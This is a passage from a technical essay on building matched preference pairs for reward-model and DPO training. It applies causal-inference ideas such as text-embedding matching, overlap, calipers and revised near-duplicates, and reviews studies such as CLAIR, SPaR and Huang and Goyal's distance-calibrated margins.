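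*Leveraging text data for causal inference using electronic health records* (Mozer, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023) is a later study of the same question that used 2,625 patients and added notes by doctors and specialists. Before matching, the two groups differed by more than 0.1 standard deviations on 15 of 46 variables from the structured records and on 16 of 30 text variables that clinicians had picked as important. Propensity matching balanced the structured variables but not all of the text variables. Adding the cosine distance between word counts to the matching improved balance on the text variables and kept the structured ones balanced. The researchers also tried embeddings from ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on medical notes, but judged word counts better at capturing clinical terms.

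The estimated gain in survival was 0.6 percentage points before matching, 9.2 after propensity matching and 7.5 after text matching. Nobody knows the true figure, so better balance is the only evidence that the text helped. Preference data also differs from this case because the correct or incorrect answer, whose effect the pairs should isolate, is part of the response. The scan was something that happened to the patient, not a property of the notes, which staff wrote around the time of admission.

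### A test with a known answer

*Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze, 2021) tests how far text matching can go wrong, using synthetic data with a known treatment effect. A hidden variable, such as a patient's social class, influenced the treatment, the outcome and the wording of the text. The treatment raised the probability of the outcome by 0.1, but an analyst who ignored the hidden variable would find a fall of 0.1, an error of 0.20. The texts came from a 16-word vocabulary, a topic model, or DistilGPT-2, a small language model.

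On the 16-word texts, matching on a topic representation reduced the error to 0.01 when the hidden variable strongly affected the wording. On the DistilGPT-2 texts, the error never fell below 0.16. Matching on a propensity score estimated from the words did somewhat better, with errors between 0.10 and 0.17.

In one setting, a simple classifier could recover the hidden variable from the words of the DistilGPT-2 texts 85% of the time, yet topic matching still had an error of 0.18. In the same setting, Wood-Doughty and colleagues reduced the error to 0.01 by training a classifier for the hidden variable on labelled examples and correcting the estimate for the classifier's known error rate.

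A confounder can thus be easy to detect in a text yet have little influence on a general-purpose distance, because many other properties also affect that distance. Measuring the confounder directly works much better, provided the builder knows what it is. Length is easy to measure because counting words needs no classifier. The benchmark did not test modern embeddings, which might do better than topics, but other properties could also outweigh the confounder in their distances.

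### Keeping only what predicts treatment and outcome

One can train an embedding for the causal question instead of using a general-purpose one. Veitch, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference*, call the result a causally sufficient embedding. One of their examples is whether including a theorem helps a computer science paper get accepted at a conference. The paper's subject is a confounder, because technical subjects call for more theorems and may have different acceptance rates. The abstract reveals the subject but also contains much that is irrelevant, and adjusting for all of it makes the estimate unreliable.

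A confounder must affect both the treatment and the outcome, so an embedding can safely discard information that does not help predict both. Veitch and colleagues prove that if adjusting for all the words would remove the confounding, so would adjusting for an embedding that preserves either the probability of treatment or the expected outcome with and without treatment. In practice, they fine-tune the language model BERT to jointly predict the treatment, the outcome and randomly hidden words.

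They tested the method on the abstracts of 11,778 real papers with simulated acceptance decisions. In one setting, the true effect was 0.06 and the unadjusted estimate was 0.14. The fine-tuned embeddings gave 0.07 or 0.09, depending on the estimator. Ordinary BERT embeddings gave −0.25 or −0.28, much worse than no adjustment. These estimates came from regression rather than matching, but they suggest that a good language model may not supply good covariates.

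Veitch and colleagues require the treatment and the outcome to lie outside the text, and preference data don't meet that requirement. If a builder fine-tunes an embedding to predict whether responses are correct, the embedding will encode correctness itself as well as the features correlated with it.

### The overlap dilemma

The trouble is that a distance for matched pairs should ignore the intended feature and register everything else. Suppose that an embedding encodes only correctness and length, so that the squared distance between two responses is

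$$D^2 = a\,(\Delta c)^2 + b\,(\Delta l)^2,$$

where $\Delta c$ is the difference in correctness, $\Delta l$ the difference in length in units of 20 words, and $a$ and $b$ the weights that the embedding gives them.

The good response about the train journey has 120 words. One bad candidate has 118 words and makes an error carrying the hour, so it differs by 1 in correctness and, in units of 20 words, by 0.1 in length. Another has 80 words and rounds the journey time to the nearest half hour, giving 3 hours 30 minutes, which is wrong according to the answer key. It differs by 0.2 in correctness and 2 in length. With weights $a$ on correctness and $b$ on length, the squared distances are $a + 0.01b$ and $0.04a + 4b$. If $a$ is more than about four times $b$, the rounded answer is the nearer neighbour, and the matched pair differs ten times as much in length as in correctness.

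An embedding that encodes the intended feature well therefore selects bad responses that are hardly worse than the good ones, along with responses that are bad only because of a labelling mistake. In the language of causal inference, overlap fails: once the embedding reveals whether a response is correct, no response with that embedding could have been otherwise. (Even without this problem, as Keith and colleagues note, overlap becomes harder to achieve as the number of covariates grows.)

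An embedding that omits length has the opposite fault, because with $b = 0$, closeness does not limit the difference in length. If correct responses in the pool average 30 words longer than incorrect ones, and length is unrelated to what the embedding encodes, they will average about 30 words longer in the matched pairs too. The size of $a$ relative to $b$ determines whether matching shrinks the shortcut difference more than the intended one.

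### What current embeddings encode

*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) suggests that $a$ can be very low for small factual errors. A language model wrote two versions of passages from encyclopedia articles, scientific abstracts, short stories and reasoning exercises. One version was a near-copy with one fact changed, such as "beryllium" in place of "magnesium". The other kept the facts but changed the style, and was usually much longer. In 99.58% of 8,327 test cases, a small embedding model with 80 million parameters placed the near-copy closer to the original than the rewrite. The average cosine similarity to the original was 0.992 for the near-copies and 0.827 for the rewrites.

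Adeola treated this as a defect, but it is useful for building matched pairs, because the nearest neighbour of a correct response would be one with the same wording and a wrong fact, if the pool contained one. Adeola then fine-tuned the model to rank the faithful rewrite first, which raised the share of cases where it did so from 0.42% to 29.37%. The fine-tuned model also gave more similar vectors to texts with the same content in different styles. Both changes would make the model worse for pairing, since a builder who wants to teach correctness should prefer an embedding that is sensitive to style and insensitive to facts.

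The experiment shows less about length. Longer rewrites were further from the originals in the untuned model, but the rewrites averaged 574 words, compared with 116 for the originals, and their style changed too. A distance that separates texts of such different lengths may still fail to reflect a consistent six-word gap.

The model may still encode factual information, despite the results on near-copies. Adeola also tested it on pairs of short sentences from SNLI, a dataset in which the second sentence may follow from the first or contradict it. The average similarity was 0.52 when the second sentence followed and 0.30 when it contradicted the first. A simple classifier using the two vectors told these cases apart 87% of the time. Contradictory sentences in SNLI often describe different scenes, so wording may explain some of the gap. Still, responses in a pool are more like these independently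 worded sentences than like near-copies, so the embedding may separate right answers from wrong ones more than the 99.58% figure suggests.

Embedding models differ in how they treat negation. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compared sentences with negated versions and with versions containing random noise. One model placed the noisy versions closer to the original, as a model that encodes meaning should, but another placed the negated versions closer. The two kinds of change were also harder to tell apart in longer sentences. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) trained simple models to predict the number of separate claims in a sentence from its embedding. For the longest tenth of sentences, the predictions were too low by about 1.5 to 2.3 claims on average. An extra claim in a long response, whether a factual error or padding, may therefore barely change the response's embedding.

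A builder can roughly measure $a$ and $b$ for a particular embedding using Adeola's design. The builder takes a few hundred correct responses and makes two copies of each, one with an error and one that is still correct but longer or friendlier. If the copies with errors are consistently closer to the originals, the embedding suits the task.

### Ways around the dilemma

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, study treatments that are part of the text, such as the politeness of a complaint letter. The full text reveals whether a letter is polite, so its propensity score is always 0 or 1. They discard the parts of the text that reflect only the treatment and keep the parts that also affect the outcome in other ways, by reducing each letter to two predictions: the expected outcome if it were polite and the expected outcome if it were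 rude. A polite letter and a rude one can have the same two predictions, so overlap becomes possible again.

They tested the method on 10,685 Amazon music reviews with simulated outcomes. Across eight settings, its average error was between 0.002 and 0.114, compared with 0.076 to 0.563 for a simpler method that used only the predicted outcomes. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in only 57% to 87% of runs, but the simpler method's intervals almost never contained it. In the raw data on real complaints to a US financial regulator, polite complaints were slightly less likely to get a reply within 15 days. After adjustment, the estimated effect of politeness was a 20 percentage point increase in the chance of a reply in that time.

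This method could help if annotators rate each response for overall quality, because a model could then predict the rating a response would get if its facts were right and if they were wrong. But an answer key labels every correct response good and every incorrect one bad, whatever its length, so the two predictions are 1 and 0 for every response and matching on them doesn't help. Ignoring length is right for a causal estimate, since length has no effect on the label. But a reward model can learn any feature that correlates with the label, whether or not the feature affects it, so builders who use an answer key need to match on whatever predicts correctness without being part of it.

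They could try to remove correctness from the embedding directly. If $u$ is a direction of length 1 along which the embedding encodes correctness, the projection

$$e' = e - (e \cdot u)\,u$$

deletes that direction and leaves the others unchanged. The difficulty is finding $u$. An obvious estimate is the average embedding of correct responses minus the average embedding of incorrect ones, but if correct responses are also longer, that direction mixes correctness with length. Suppose the embedding has just these two coordinates, $(c, l)$, and the averages differ equally on both. Then $u = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, and the projection preserves only the difference $c - l$. Two responses with opposite labels now coincide when the correct one is longer by exactly as much as it is more correct. Matching on the projected embedding would build the shortcut into every pair.

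Pairs that differ only in a fact, such as Adeola's altered copies, would give a better estimate of $u$. But a builder with enough of those pairs could train on them directly, without searching a pool for neighbours.

Editing the text before embedding it is cruder but easier to check. In the train-journey example, a builder could replace every figure with a placeholder, so that two responses with the same working but different results would have identical embeddings. *CAUSALCITE* (Kumar, Jin and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much one scientific paper contributed to the citations of another. Before embedding titles and abstracts, it deletes numerical results and phrases such as "state-of-the-art", because these may be consequences of the influence it is meant to measure. When the outcome was political slant in news articles, Mozer and colleagues matched only on nouns and verbs to avoid matching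 on slanted language. Masking works less well if the error is in the reasoning, because the builder would have to find the faulty sentence first.

Exact matching on named shortcuts addresses the other half of the dilemma. The builder can require the two responses to have nearly the same word count, the same number of bullet points and the same layout, whatever the embedding encodes. This is the most reliable way to control a feature that is easy to measure, and it does not depend on the value of $b$. However, it controls only the features the builder names, and each added requirement rules out more candidates.

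These methods can be combined. Kumar and colleagues first required papers to have the same publication year, then used a keyword search to find 100 candidates, and finally ranked those by the cosine similarity of their edited texts. In general, they recommend applying strict requirements before similarity. They also averaged over up to ten neighbours, because the citation count of a single match varies too much. The medical studies similarly used a caliper on the propensity score and a text distance within it.

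For the train journey example, a builder could mask the figures, keep only wrong responses within 5% of the correct one's word count, and choose the nearest of those by embedding. The embedding is then needed only to control tone, order of explanation and other properties that are hard to list. The correct response could still be longer in every pair, for example 126 words against 120, which is within the 5% limit, so the builder also has to vary which response is longer.

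## Pairing existing responses by nearest neighbour

After choosing a distance measure, a builder collects a pool of responses, labels each one good or bad, and sets a caliper, which is the maximum distance at which two responses count as a match. The builder then pairs each good response with its nearest bad one within the caliper and discards the responses left without a partner.

### From a pool to a set of pairs

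The simplest pool consists of many responses to each prompt from a single language model. If the pool has several sources, each should supply both good and bad responses. Taking the good responses from a strong model and the bad ones from a weak model saves labelling, but then no bad response has the strong model's habits, so overlap fails and matching can't repair the pool. Huang and Goyal tried this with 60,000 prompts, always treating Gemma 2's response as better than Mistral's. The Llama 2 model they trained on these pairs used more emojis and bold text, as Gemma's responses did, and its raw win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, fell from 10.4% to 9.0%. A similar trial on grade school maths used human annotators' solutions as the chosen responses and the model's own solutions as the rejected ones. Accuracy dropped from 23.9% to 18.2%, and the model began to produce repetitive, nonsensical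 calculations.

The builder labels responses before pairing them, because finding the nearest bad response requires knowing which responses are bad. This takes little effort with an answer key. If people do the judging, the builder can instead find close pairs first and ask annotators only about those, but in many of those pairs both responses will be right or both will be wrong. If three quarters of the responses are right and closeness is unrelated to correctness, only 37.5% of the pairs will contain one right and one wrong response.

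For propensity scores, the traditional caliper is a quarter of a standard deviation, as King and Nielsen (2019) note in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*. Embedding distances have no standard caliper, and their scale varies between models. A builder can find the scale by measuring the distance from a response to a copy with one number changed, and the distance between two random responses to the same prompt. A caliper near the distance between random responses excludes almost no pairs.

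The builder must also decide whether one bad response may appear in several pairs. Suppose the builder samples 20 answers to the train-journey question, 15 right and five wrong. Without reuse, there are at most five pairs, and ten right answers are left unused. With reuse, there can be 15 pairs, but each wrong answer appears in three of them on average. If one wrong answer opens with "Great question!" and is the nearest neighbour of ten right answers, that phrase appears in the rejected response of ten pairs.

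*Large Sample Properties of Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects* (Abadie and Imbens, 2006) analyses matching with reuse, which gives closer matches because every partner stays available. *On the inconsistency of matching without replacement* (2019) shows that if reuse is forbidden, the error in the estimated effect may persist however large the dataset becomes. In the train example, right answers outnumber wrong ones by three to one. If that ratio also holds among answers of a particular length and style, then without reuse two thirds of those right answers must be paired with wrong answers of a different length or style, or left unpaired. Sampling more answers doesn't change the ratio. A sensible compromise is to cap reuse, for example at three pairs per response.

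Discarding unmatched responses changes what the dataset covers. A tight caliper keeps careful answers that contain a slip and drops bare wrong guesses, because they resemble no right answer. The reward model is then not trained on crude errors, which reinforcement learning may well produce. King and Nielsen accept such discards in causal studies if researchers say which population remains. A reward model still has to score responses like the excluded ones, so its builder should at least keep those for testing.

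### Pairing within one prompt or across prompts

Searching across prompts gives a far larger pool of responses to match. The wrong answer closest to a right answer about a train journey may be one about a bus journey. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that the Bradley–Terry model permits pairs from different prompts.

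They compared the two designs using responses from six language models to prompts from two datasets, with 40,000 comparisons labelled by an existing reward model. They then used each newly trained reward model to choose the best of 500 responses. The models trained on random pairs from different prompts chose better responses than those trained on pairs from the same prompt.

In a further test, Sun and colleagues scored ten responses to each prompt and paired the two in the middle of the ranking, which were about equally good. Reward models trained on these same-prompt pairs often failed to improve the choice of responses at all. Random pairs from the same prompt had an average quality gap close to that of the middle-ranked pairs. When they instead paired the best of the ten with the worst, crossing prompts mattered much less. This suggests that crossing prompts had helped mainly by widening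 the gap in quality between paired responses.

Pairing responses across prompts has two drawbacks for a dataset meant to isolate correctness. Right answers come disproportionately from easy questions, so a reward model can learn to give easy questions higher scores. Standard DPO also stops working, because the prompt term in its score cancels only when both responses share a prompt. However, cross-prompt pairs do constrain the offsets between prompts, which Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found to be arbitrary in pairwise reward models. Pairing within a prompt is the safer default. If the pool is too small for that, a builder could pair responses across prompts only when the prompts are nearly identical, such as the same timetable question with different times.

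### How many responses a close match needs

Close matches quickly become scarce as the number of ways in which responses can differ increases. Abadie and Imbens prove that with $k$ continuous covariates and $N$ candidates, the distance to the nearest candidate shrinks in proportion to

$$N^{-1/k}.$$

King and Nielsen quote a formula for the average distance to the nearest candidate when three covariates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 1,000 candidates, the formula gives a distance of 0.055, and halving that takes 8,000 candidates. With $k$ covariates, halving the distance takes $2^k$ times as many candidates.

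| Continuous dimensions | Growth in the pool that halves the gap | Fall in the gap if the pool grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 times | 54% |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 21% |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 11% |
| 768, a common embedding size | about $10^{231}$ times | 0.3% |

If the builder pairs responses within prompts, $N$ is the number of bad responses to one prompt, so adding prompts gives more pairs but doesn't make them closer.

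The error in an estimated treatment effect depends on these leftover distances. Abadie and Imbens show that in a given sample the bias is at most of order $N^{-1/k}$. Averaged over many samples, the bias can be smaller because some differences cancel, but in general it shrinks no faster than $N^{-2/k}$. At that rate, halving the average bias with ten dimensions takes 32 times the data.

In Abadie and Imbens's formula, the average gap between a point and its nearest match depends on the slope of the candidates' density, so matches tend to lie on the side where candidates are more common. Suppose wrong answers to the train question are mostly short. A right answer of 120 words then has more potential partners just below 120 words than just above, so its nearest wrong neighbour is more often shorter than longer. Nearest-neighbour pairing thus tends to leave small length differences that mostly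 point the same way, which makes length a reliable shortcut.

The last row of the table is almost certainly too pessimistic. Abadie and Imbens assume that the covariates fill their whole space, but a model's responses to one timetable question probably vary in far fewer ways than the embedding has coordinates. If the responses lie close to a ten-dimensional surface in the 768-dimensional space, the relevant $k$ is about ten. In large samples, features with only a few possible values, such as whether the response is a list, don't count towards $k$ either.

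A dataset builder can estimate the effective dimension by measuring the typical nearest-neighbour distance in the pool with 100 candidates and then with 1,000. A fall of about 21% suggests ten dimensions, and a fall of 11% suggests twenty. The builder can also use the estimate to judge whether more sampling is worth the money. Even at ten dimensions, going from ten bad candidates per prompt to 100 would reduce the distance to the nearest one by only a fifth.

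### Whether discarding distant pairs improves balance

King and Nielsen showed that tightening the caliper in propensity score matching can worsen the balance it is meant to improve. Matching on the score balances the groups overall but doesn't necessarily make the two members of a pair alike. Once all the remaining pairs have nearly equal scores, dropping those with the largest score gaps amounts to dropping pairs at random, which makes balance worse.

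Their smallest example is perfectly balanced, with one man and one woman in each of the treated and untreated groups. If one person leaves each group at random, half the time the two who remain are a man and a woman. In larger samples, the expected squared difference between the group averages is proportional to $1/n$, so it grows as the sample shrinks.

King and Nielsen found this pattern in real data, including a survey of 3,141 Kenyans about civic education and a study of 2,627 country-years on whether sudden cuts in foreign aid lead to conflict. In both, discarding pairs increased imbalance from the first pair onwards. The traditional caliper of a quarter of a standard deviation made balance worse in the Kenyan data and no better in the aid data.

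Matching directly on the covariates did not have this problem. King and Nielsen discarded the pairs with the largest Mahalanobis distance, which compares the covariates after adjusting for their spread and correlation. Imbalance fell throughout, because each discarded pair was badly matched. The problem can start only much later, when the remaining pairs are so close that their distances no longer show which are worse matched.

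Nearest-neighbour pairing on an embedding is direct distance matching, so the criticism applies to it much less. But King and Nielsen also warn that very high-dimensional data may contain no good matches. If all good responses are about equally far from their nearest partners, ranking the pairs by distance means little, and a stricter caliper again discards pairs more or less at random.

Wan (2026) defends propensity scores in *Examining the Efficacy of Coarsened Exact Matching*. King and Nielsen's measures use absolute distances, so chance differences between people with the same score don't cancel out, even when they go in both directions. In Wan's view, imbalance rises only because chance has more effect in a smaller sample, not because of a systematic difference that would bias the estimate. *Propensity Score Matching* (2024) made the same objection earlier.

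Wan's simulations mostly compare propensity scores with coarsened exact matching, which sorts each variable into bins and pairs people who fall in the same bins. With seven variables and 5,000 people, fine bins lost so much data that the estimates became unstable. Coarse bins kept more people but left systematic differences inside each bin, which do not shrink as the sample grows. A 5% limit on word count can leave the same kind of difference. The simulations provide little evidence against distance matching, and Wan grants that matching on the covariates is more precise when it yields about as many pairs. Wan's defence of propensity scores also assumes that the score is correctly specified, which is hard to achieve for text.

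Wan's emphasis on direction is right for preference data too. But a builder trains on one dataset, not on the average of thousands, so chance imbalance matters if the dataset is small. If the length difference within pairs has a standard deviation of 60 words and a true average of zero, the observed average will typically be off by 0.6 words in 10,000 pairs and by six words in 100 pairs. A caliper that leaves only 100 pairs can therefore create an average length difference by chance.

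### Small distance or large quality gap

The ratio of quality gap to distance that Huang and Goyal used, mentioned in the first section, is the distance-calibrated reward margin, or DCRM:

$$\text{DCRM}(y^+, y^-) = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}.$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the margin, the gap between the scores that an existing reward model, ArmoRM, gives the two responses. The edit distance $e_\Delta$ counts the tokens (words or pieces of words) to insert, delete or replace, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities that the untrained language model assigns to the responses. Subtracting 0.5 makes the value zero when the scores are equal. A pair with a margin of 0.02 and a combined distance of 200 gets $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$, which is higher than the $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ for a pair with a larger margin of 0.03 but a combined distance of 500.

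The usual method samples several responses to a prompt and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. Huang and Goyal's best-of-$N^2$ pairing considers every possible pair and keeps the one with the highest DCRM. They sampled five responses per prompt from each source and trained three small language models with DPO. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, as judged by GPT-4o mini.

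| Model trained | Source of the responses | Pairs with the largest margin | Pairs with the highest DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Itself | 22.36% | 22.41% |
| Llama 2 7B | Mistral | 15.49% | 17.42% |
| Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 and Mistral | 16.20% | 16.82% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Itself | 22.80% | 24.77% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral | 19.43% | 21.73% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 and Mistral | 21.72% | 24.53% |
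| Gemma 2B | Itself | 27.03% | 28.08% |
| Gemma 2B | Mistral | 22.96% | 26.71% |
| Gemma 2B | Llama 3 and Mistral | 24.41% | 26.14% |

Taking distance into account helped in all nine cases, by 1.8 points on average. The gain was smallest for Llama 2 trained on its own responses. Huang and Goyal suspect that those responses were already too similar for reselection to make much difference.

They also used that setting when they removed parts of the formula one at a time. Arena-Hard, in the last column, is a second chat benchmark.

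| Rule for choosing Llama 2's pairs | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 12.57% | 8.90% |
| Largest margin | 22.36% | 16.67% |
| Margin relative to both distances | 22.41% | 16.07% |
| Margin relative to edit distance only | 22.10% | 15.62% |
| Margin relative to log-probability difference only | 24.04% | 14.61% |
| Smallest distance, whatever the margin | 14.81% | 12.97% |

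Choosing the closest pairs regardless of margin lost more than three quarters of the AlpacaEval gain from training, while choosing by margin regardless of distance lost essentially none of it. This is the study's most discouraging result for builders who plan to pair responses only by nearest neighbour. However, it comes from general chat, where a reward model's score defines quality and two close responses are usually about equally good. When two close responses answer a timetable question, one can be right and the other wrong.

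The DCRM pairs were not near-duplicates either. After reselection, the responses in a pair still differed by 197 to 458 token edits on average, depending on the model and source. To see whether the remaining differences were the intended ones, Huang and Goyal had GPT-4o mini name the three most prominent differences in each of 200 pairs. They then calculated the share of these differences that concerned a relevant quality, such as correctness, and favoured the chosen response. For the two Llama models, reselection changed this share by between −0.3 and +2.8 percentage points, and the share never exceeded 45%. Preferring closer pairs therefore improved the trained models somewhat but did little to isolate the intended features.

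Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue for large margins in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They derive that larger and more consistent differences in reward bring the loss on a finite dataset closer to the expected loss. In tests with three open models, filtering data by this difference gave more accurate reward models and better-aligned language models, and the result also held for DPO.

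This conflicts with choosing the closest pairs regardless of their margin, but not with matching itself. Lin and colleagues measure the gap in reward, while matching limits the other differences between responses. The correct answer about the train and the one that gets the hour wrong are far apart in correctness but almost identical as texts, so the pair has both a large quality gap and a close match. When the pool has no such pairs, the builder must give up either closeness or the quality gap. On present evidence, the quality gap matters more for general performance. Neither study tested whether it also matters more for teaching one intended feature.

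Maximising the margin can also cause problems. If the reward model that supplies the scores favours long responses, the pairs with the largest margins will tend to have large length differences, and the new model will inherit the bias. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a related failure in personalised writing, where some methods pair the responses that the model's own implicit reward ranks highest and lowest. Training on such pairs may improve the objective while making the writing worse. Sun and colleagues' error bounds favour comparisons between responses fairly close in reward, because when one response is almost certain to win, the label gives little information about how much better it is.

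A good scoring rule can also produce poor training pairs. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026), two rules ranked the same pool of responses, and each produced 4,000 pairs for the same base model and training recipe. The model trained on one set scored 0.758 on a measure of answers over 16 attempts, and the model trained on the other scored 0.596. A rule chosen for picking the single best response did not produce the best pairs. DPO also learns from the rejected response, so builders should judge a pairing rule by the model trained on its pairs.

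### Wrong labels among close pairs

Small quality gaps also make labels less reliable. Sun and colleagues assume that an annotator's probability of picking the better response rises from one half as the true gap $\Delta r$ grows. In their experiments, this probability is $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)$, where $\beta$ measures the annotator's care. With $\beta = 1$, the annotator picks the better response 88% of the time when the gap is 2, but only 55% of the time when it is 0.2. They varied $\beta$ so that between 5% and 38% of the labels were wrong. Bradley–Terry reward models outperformed ordinary classifiers, which learn from each response separately, when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifiers did better with noisier labels.

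An answer key avoids this problem, but any mistakes it makes are likely to end up in the matched pairs. Suppose that one of the 15 right answers about the train gives the time as "200 minutes" instead of 3 hours 20 minutes, and the key marks it wrong. Its working is the same as in the other right answers, so it may be the nearest "bad" neighbour of all 14. If so, with unlimited reuse, a 5% error rate in the labels makes every pair for that prompt meaningless. Random pairing would use the mislabelled answer in about one pair in six, as would matching without reuse if every bad response were paired.

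This is another reason to cap reuse and to check the labels again after pairing. The second check covers only the matched pairs, so it can be slower and more expensive than the first. A builder can also require a minimum gap in the intended feature, then find the nearest neighbour among the remaining responses. For the train journey, that rule would exclude the mislabelled "200 minutes" and the answer rounded to 3 hours 30 minutes. If the pool contains an answer with the slip over the hour, that answer should then be the nearest neighbour.

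## Writing a near-duplicate by revising a response

If the pool contains no wrong answer close to a good one, the builder can write one. For example, the builder can take a correct answer about the train journey, change 3 hours 20 minutes to 4 hours 20 minutes, and keep every other word. The edited copy becomes the rejected response. The builder can also repair a wrong answer and use the edited copy as the chosen response. A person, a program or a language model can do the editing.

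### Changing the feature directly

Revising a response is an intervention in the causal sense, because the reviser copies a text and changes one part of it. Revision therefore doesn't need overlap in the existing data. If every correct answer in the pool is long, a reviser can still write a short correct one. Revision can also produce pairs for questions that the model always or never answers correctly, where matching finds none.

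The pair isolates the intended feature only if the reviser changes nothing else, which can be hard to do. If the reviser alters only the final figure in the train answer, the working no longer leads to the result, and a reward model could learn to detect the contradiction without learning to subtract. Carrying the error through the working removes the contradiction but changes more of the text. Repairing a flawed response has an advantage over corrupting a correct one, because the rejected response then contains a mistake the model really made. A mistake invented by the reviser may not resemble those that appear during reinforcement learning.

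### A test with planted differences

*SPaR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contains the most direct test of whether such pairs teach the right feature. One task was to write a letter a given number of times, such as twelve copies of "a", with either capitals or lowercase allowed. The rejected responses were all in lowercase. The correct responses were in capitals in one set of pairs and in lowercase in the other. The model trained on the set with capitals quickly learned to write capitals, but it was worse at writing the right number of letters than the model trained on the all-lowercase set.

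In another task, the model had to write a story with given first and last sentences. The rejected story lacked one of the two. Training improved accuracy when the chosen response was the same story with both sentences in place, but lowered it when the chosen response told a different story.

The linear model predicts the result for capitals from pair differences of (1, 1) and (1, 0). The experiment exaggerates the usual problem, since capitals went with correctness in every pair. The researchers also constructed the pairs to be clean, so the experiment shows the value of a perfect revision but not that a language model can produce one.

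In the full method, a refiner language model takes a response that breaks an instruction and tries successive repairs until it labels one correct. The repaired pairs had a string similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.85 for independently sampled responses. Leaving out the refinement data lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's score by 2.6 points on the strictest measure of IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check.

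However, revision does not guarantee correct labels. After three rounds of training, the refiner judged 90.5% of its own repairs successful, while GPT-4o accepted 79%. Dataset builders who have an answer key should check every revised answer against it.

### CLAIR and its four datasets

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) provides the main historical comparison of revised and unrevised pairs. Its method, CLAIR, samples a response from the model in training and prompts a stronger model to improve it slightly. The paper's four datasets use the same 32,000 prompts, with Llama 3 8B as the model in training and GPT-4 Turbo as the reviser or judge. In the table, word overlap is the share of distinct tokens in a pair that appear in both responses.

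| Dataset | Chosen response | Rejected response | Word overlap | Edit distance (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4 Turbo's revision of the rejected response | Llama's response | 43% | 1,108 |
| On-policy judge | The better of two Llama responses | The worse of the two | 39% | 1,258 |
| Off-policy judge | The better of two responses by other models | The worse of the two | 18% | 1,203 |
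| Stronger Preferred | GPT-4 Turbo's own response | Llama's response | 24% | 1,607 |

The revised pairs are the closest on both measures, but they are not near-duplicates. Two independent Llama responses were only 150 characters further apart. In the example D'Oosterlinck and colleagues print, the revision corrects a count of Parisian restaurants from two to three, as one would want, but it also adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital and drops the closing question. The instruction was to make the answer "clearer, more correct, and more engaging", so the pairs trained for at least three features at once.

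They trained Llama on each dataset for 18 epochs and tested it after each epoch on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. The table gives the best change from Llama's score before this training, in percentage points, on two versions of the benchmark. APO-zero is a training objective that explicitly raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one.

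| Dataset | DPO, June version | APO-zero, June version | DPO, August version | APO-zero, August version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | +0.55 | +7.65 | +5.05 | +5.95 |
| On-policy judge | +4.00 | +4.65 | +5.20 | +5.35 |
| Off-policy judge | +1.10 | +0.80 | +4.30 | +4.65 |
| Stronger Preferred | −5.00 | −1.70 | −3.10 | −4.85 |

The contrast between the top and bottom rows is good evidence that the differences within pairs matter. GPT-4 Turbo wrote or revised every chosen response in both datasets, and Llama wrote every rejected one, yet the unrevised pairs made the model worse with either objective. The harm came from the comparison with rejected responses, not from poor chosen responses. When D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained the model only to imitate the unrevised chosen responses, its score on the August version rose by 5.05 points, compared with 2.70 for the revised ones.

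The evidence that revision beats ordinary sampling is weaker. With DPO, pairs of judged Llama responses did better than revised pairs on both the June and August versions. With APO-zero, the revised pairs led by 3 points in June and 0.6 in August. The June benchmark has 988 questions, so chance alone moves a score by about 1.6 points, and picking the best of 18 checkpoints adds to the uncertainty.

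A general benchmark also doesn't show which feature the model learned. Just over half of the 7.65-point gain came from trivia questions, where the score rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. The score on MMLU's exam questions fell from 43.7% to 39.0%, even though the dataset was meant to teach correctness.

A more specific warning is that training on the revised pairs lengthened the model's answers on a chat benchmark, by 520 characters with APO-zero and 966 with DPO. Training on the judged Llama pairs lengthened them by 484 and 341 characters, respectively. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had discarded revisions that changed a response's length too much, but such a filter, like the 5% limit on word count, still allows small differences that consistently go in one direction.

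*VaPR* (2025) creates rejected responses by editing responses about images. Its pairs match more closely in style and length than those made by the other methods it compares, even when responses exceed 100 tokens. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) trained models to draft replies to patients' messages, using pairs built by agents that improve one aspect of a reply at a time, such as empathy or questions about symptoms. On a public test set, the DPO-trained models scored 0.58 for covering the same themes as clinicians' replies, compared with 0.50 after fine-tuning on real replies. On a second test set, the scores were 0.59 and 0.60 respectively. These results suggest that revised pairs are useful, but they don't show what the models learned from the differences within each pair.

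### The reviser's fingerprint

In CLAIR, GPT-4 Turbo revised every chosen response and no rejected response, so any of its writing habits could help predict the label. It was instructed not to mention that its answer was a revision, but that removes only the most obvious sign of its involvement.

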